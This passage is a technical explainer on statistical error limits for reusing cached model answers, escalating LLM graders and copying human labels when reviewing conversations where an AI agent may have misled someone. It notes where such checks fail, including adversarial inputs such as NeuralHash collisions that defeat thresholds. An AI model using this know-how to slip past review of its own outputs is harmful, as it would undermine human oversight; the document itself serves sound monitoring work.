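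Surplus stayed within the limit in all 15 combinations of data and limit. vCache exceeded it in one of them, by up to 43%. But on prompts sorted by class, vCache reused slightly more answers at the 1% limit, 38.9% against 36.4% for Surplus. The evidence that Surplus stays within its limit comes from these tests, not from a theorem.

Measuring similarity better is another way to reuse more answers. *MVR-cache* (2026) reports that comparing prompts in segments allowed more reuse than vCache within the same error limit. Cui and colleagues found a smaller benefit on web searches, where reuse rose from 3.01% to 3.17%.

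### Graders that pass on difficult cases

A developer can apply the same idea to a model that grades answers. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) first use a cheap model to judge which of two answers people would prefer. If its confidence is too low, the software passes the comparison to a stronger model, and if no model is confident enough, it gives no verdict.

To measure confidence, the researchers show a model several sets of example judgements, each representing a different person, and check how far its answers agree. They then use 500 human-labelled comparisons to choose the confidence thresholds, testing the strictest first. A threshold passes only if the highest plausible error rate is within a set limit. For example, if the model judges 300 of the comparisons and disagrees with people on 21, its measured error rate is 7%, but the true rate could plausibly be as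 high as 9.3%, so the threshold would pass a 10% limit but not an 8% one.

The table shows the results for summaries of online posts when the target was 90% agreement with people. Each method ran on 1,000 random splits of the data.

| Method | Comparisons judged | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 judges everything | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4 judges when it is at least 90% confident | 89.6% | 42.0% |
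| GPT-4, with the loosest threshold that met the target on the 500 | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| Three models, with the upper limit | 55.7% | 90.8% |

The last two methods judged almost the same share of comparisons, but using the upper limit nearly doubled the chance of meeting the target. The models are old, though the statistical method works with any grader.

A 1% limit would need much more human work. To be 90% sure that at most 1% of a grader's verdicts are wrong, a developer has to check at least 230 of them and find no mistakes. If the grader is confident about only a fifth of items, people have to label about 1,150 items to get 230 confident verdicts.

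The cases left for people are also harder. Human judges agreed with one another 90.2% of the time on comparisons that the models judged and 81.5% of the time on those the models did not judge.

### Correcting an error rate without correcting the labels

Sometimes a developer only wants to know how many copied labels are wrong. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine a few human labels with many model predictions to estimate such a quantity. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) gives the formula for an average:

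**average prediction on the large set + average of (human label − prediction) on the small set**

Suppose a model checks 100,000 copied labels and flags 4.0% as wrong. People check a random 500 of them and find 30 mistakes. In that sample, the model flagged 22 of the 30 mistakes and 2 correct labels, so its total of 24 was 6 too low, or 1.2% of the sample. Adding this to the 4.0% gives a corrected error rate of 5.2%, give or take 1.2 points. The human checks alone would put the rate at 6.0%, give or take 2.1 points.

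The formula doesn't identify which other labels are wrong. The developer now expects about 5,200 mistakes, but the model has flagged only 4,000 labels, and some of those are correct.

A poor model can make the estimate worse. If it had flagged 4% of labels at random, the margin would have been about 2.7 points, wider than with the human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this by adapting to the quality of the predictions.

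### Many copies of one verdict

All these guarantees are weaker than they look if the calibration items' verdicts were copied from a few source verdicts. Suppose 999 items get their verdicts from ten sources, each copied to about 100 items. If one source verdict is wrong, about 100 items are wrong together, so the calibration set provides little more evidence than ten independent items would.

Lee, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, use the example of children from several classrooms to describe the same problem, since classmates tend to resemble one another. They give each classroom the same total weight, and their guarantee then covers a child from a new classroom. For copied labels, the operator can group items by their closest source verdict and draw one item at random from each group. The *n* in the formula becomes the number of source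 verdicts, so a 1% limit needs at least 99 of them, however many copies each has.

This limit counts every verdict equally, including a verdict on content that goes viral. A more recent method, *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (2026), assumes that a group's size does not predict how its members behave. That assumption is doubtful here, because widely shared items may well be more controversial than obscure ones.

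A cap on copies solves part of the problem. Suppose software must stop after 100 items until somebody reviews the verdict again. The operator can then define the loss for each verdict as its number of wrong copies divided by 100. This loss can't exceed 1, so conformal risk control applies to the total number of wrong copies. If the operator checks one random item per verdict, a mistake in a group of 20 items counts as 20 ÷ 100, or 0.2. The fewest source verdicts needed for calibration is

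**cap ÷ (limit × average items per verdict) − 1**

With a 1% limit, an average of 20 items and a cap of 100, the operator needs 499 verdicts. Raising the cap to 100,000 increases that number to 499,999, so without a fairly low cap the operator could never collect enough verdicts.

Lee and colleagues don't cover new items in a group already in the sample, but most future copies will come from verdicts already in the bank. The operator should therefore check the most-copied verdicts directly.

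### When the traffic changes

Calibration items from March may not represent conversations in June. If at most 2% of the traffic has changed, the rate of wrong copies can rise by at most two percentage points, from 1% to 3%. Angelopoulos and colleagues also give a bound for cases where every calibration item may come from a different source, but it adds up the differences for all the items. With 999 items that each differ by 0.1%, the bound exceeds 100% and is useless.

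If the operator knows what has changed, it can adjust the weights of the items in the calibration set. For example, if medical questions become twice as common, each medical item should count twice. This doesn't help with kinds of conversation that the set doesn't contain.

Cui and colleagues tested an extreme change by sorting the prompts by class. A threshold calibrated on the first 10% of them led to 11 to 13 times as many wrong answers as a 1% limit allowed.

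Random checks can reveal such a failure. Surplus runs the model on a small random share of the questions it could have answered from storage. If it checks 5% of them, each mistake it finds represents about 19 more among the questions it didn't check. Cui and colleagues prove that this estimate is right on average whatever order the questions arrive in, although it can be too high or too low at any moment. When the estimated number of mistakes exceeds the allowance, Surplus becomes stricter. *Conformal Annotation with Randomized Expert Review* (2026) also uses random expert checks and gives a long-run limit on errors among unchecked items, even if the incoming cases change arbitrarily.

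Jung and colleagues tested a milder change by choosing thresholds using answers from some chatbots and applying them to answers from others. The thresholds still met the target in more than 90% of runs, but all the answers came from the same website.

### Attackers and mistaken labels

An attacker chooses inputs after the operator has set the threshold, so they aren't exchangeable with the calibration items. Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest calculating the worst loss that any allowed change to each calibration item could cause. This works against small changes that the operator can list or search. But if an attacker can make almost any picture match something in the bank, as researchers did with NeuralHash, the worst loss is 1 for almost every item, and the only safe threshold is one at which no verdicts are copied. An operator can promise a limit only for ordinary traffic, and needs separate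 defences against attacks.

The guarantees also depend on the calibration labels being correct. *Many Steps into One* (2026) tested a version of vCache on tasks where the underlying model was right only 8% to 38% of the time. Between 62% and 92% of the reused answers were wrong, because the limit covers only how often they differ from the model's own answers. A developer who calibrates copied labels against a model's verdicts has the same problem. In Cui and colleagues' tests on web searches, the benchmark's labels were more lenient than human reviewers' judgments, so the true error rate was probably higher than the measured one.

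If software disagrees with the human labels on at most 1% of items and 2% of the labels are wrong, the true error rate could be as high as 3%. Wrong labels can also make the threshold too strict. Suppose software copies labels to 200 of the 999 calibration items and reviewers wrongly mark 2% of those copies as mistakes. Four correct copies would then count as mistakes, using up almost half of the nine allowed. As in an audit, a second person should check the disagreements.

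### An average that hides one group

Suppose 5% of conversations are in Welsh and 12% of these get a wrong label, compared with 0.4% of the others. The overall rate is still about 1%.

The simplest remedy is to set a separate threshold for each language, which requires at least 99 calibration items per language for a 1% limit. If the operator must use one threshold for all languages, the strictest of the separate thresholds keeps every group within the limit, as Angelopoulos and colleagues prove. The operator has to name the groups in advance. A rare language may never provide 99 items, in which case people should judge all conversations in that language.

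Groups can also overlap. Angelopoulos used 1,000 criminal records to correct predictions of reoffending for three racial groups and both sexes at once, and the average bias in each group almost disappeared. A developer could correct a grader's confidence scores this way, but that would not limit the wrong copies in each group.

### A worked budget

Suppose a developer's software flags 100,000 conversations a month in which an AI agent may have misled somebody. Reviewers choose 5,000 of them as source verdicts, so each verdict is the closest one for 20 conversations on average. A person decides any case that could cut off a customer's access. For the other uses, the developer sets stricter limits where mistakes do more harm:

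| What the label does | Conversations | Limit on wrong copies | Wrong copies allowed | Cap before re-review | Fewest calibration verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds to an internal statistic | 50,000 | 3% | 1,500 | 200 | 333 |
| Closes a case unread | 30,000 | 1% | 300 | 100 | 499 |
| Adds an answer to training data | 20,000 | 0.5% | 100 | 40 | 399 |

The smallest calibration sets allow no wrong copies, so the developer reserves 2,000 human labels a month and divides them into three sets of 600, 800 and 600. For verdicts of average size, these sets allow about eight, three and one wrong copies, respectively.

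Suppose the resulting thresholds let software label 70,000 conversations. Reviewers read the 25,000 that fall outside the thresholds. Two people judge each source verdict, which takes another 10,000 readings. Reviewers also check a random 10% of the labels used for training and 2% of the others, about 2,500 in all. With the calibration labels and perhaps 100 re-reviews, the total is about 39,600 readings a month, compared with 100,000 if one person read each conversation.

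The training labels need more checks because the developer allows so few mistakes in them. If 100 labels are wrong, checking 10% of them all will find about ten errors and give an estimate of about 90 for the rest, and this estimate will usually be within 60 of the true number. Checking 2% would find only about two. If the estimate for any use exceeds the number of errors allowed, software stops copying labels for that use until the developer has recalibrated.

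Source verdicts expire after 90 days, or sooner if the developer changes the labelling guide, the embedding model or the agent itself. The parts of this budget have different kinds of support:

| Part of the budget | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Thresholds | A theorem, if new verdicts resemble the calibration ones and the human labels are right |
| Error counts from random checks | A theorem that holds even when traffic changes, though the counts are imprecise |
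| Re-review after many copies | Platform practice, since Meta pauses banked items with many matches |
| Two reviewers for each verdict | Practice at some organisations that run hash databases |
| Human decisions on severe actions | Practice that Apple and Discord both planned |
| The sizes of the limits and caps | Judgement |
| Expiry after 90 days and monthly recalibration | Judgement, though Cui and colleagues showed that an old threshold can fail badly |
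| Treating a re-reviewed verdict as new | Judgement |

The last assumption is probably the weakest. If the second review repeats the first one's mistake, software can copy the wrong verdict another 100 times before anyone checks again.
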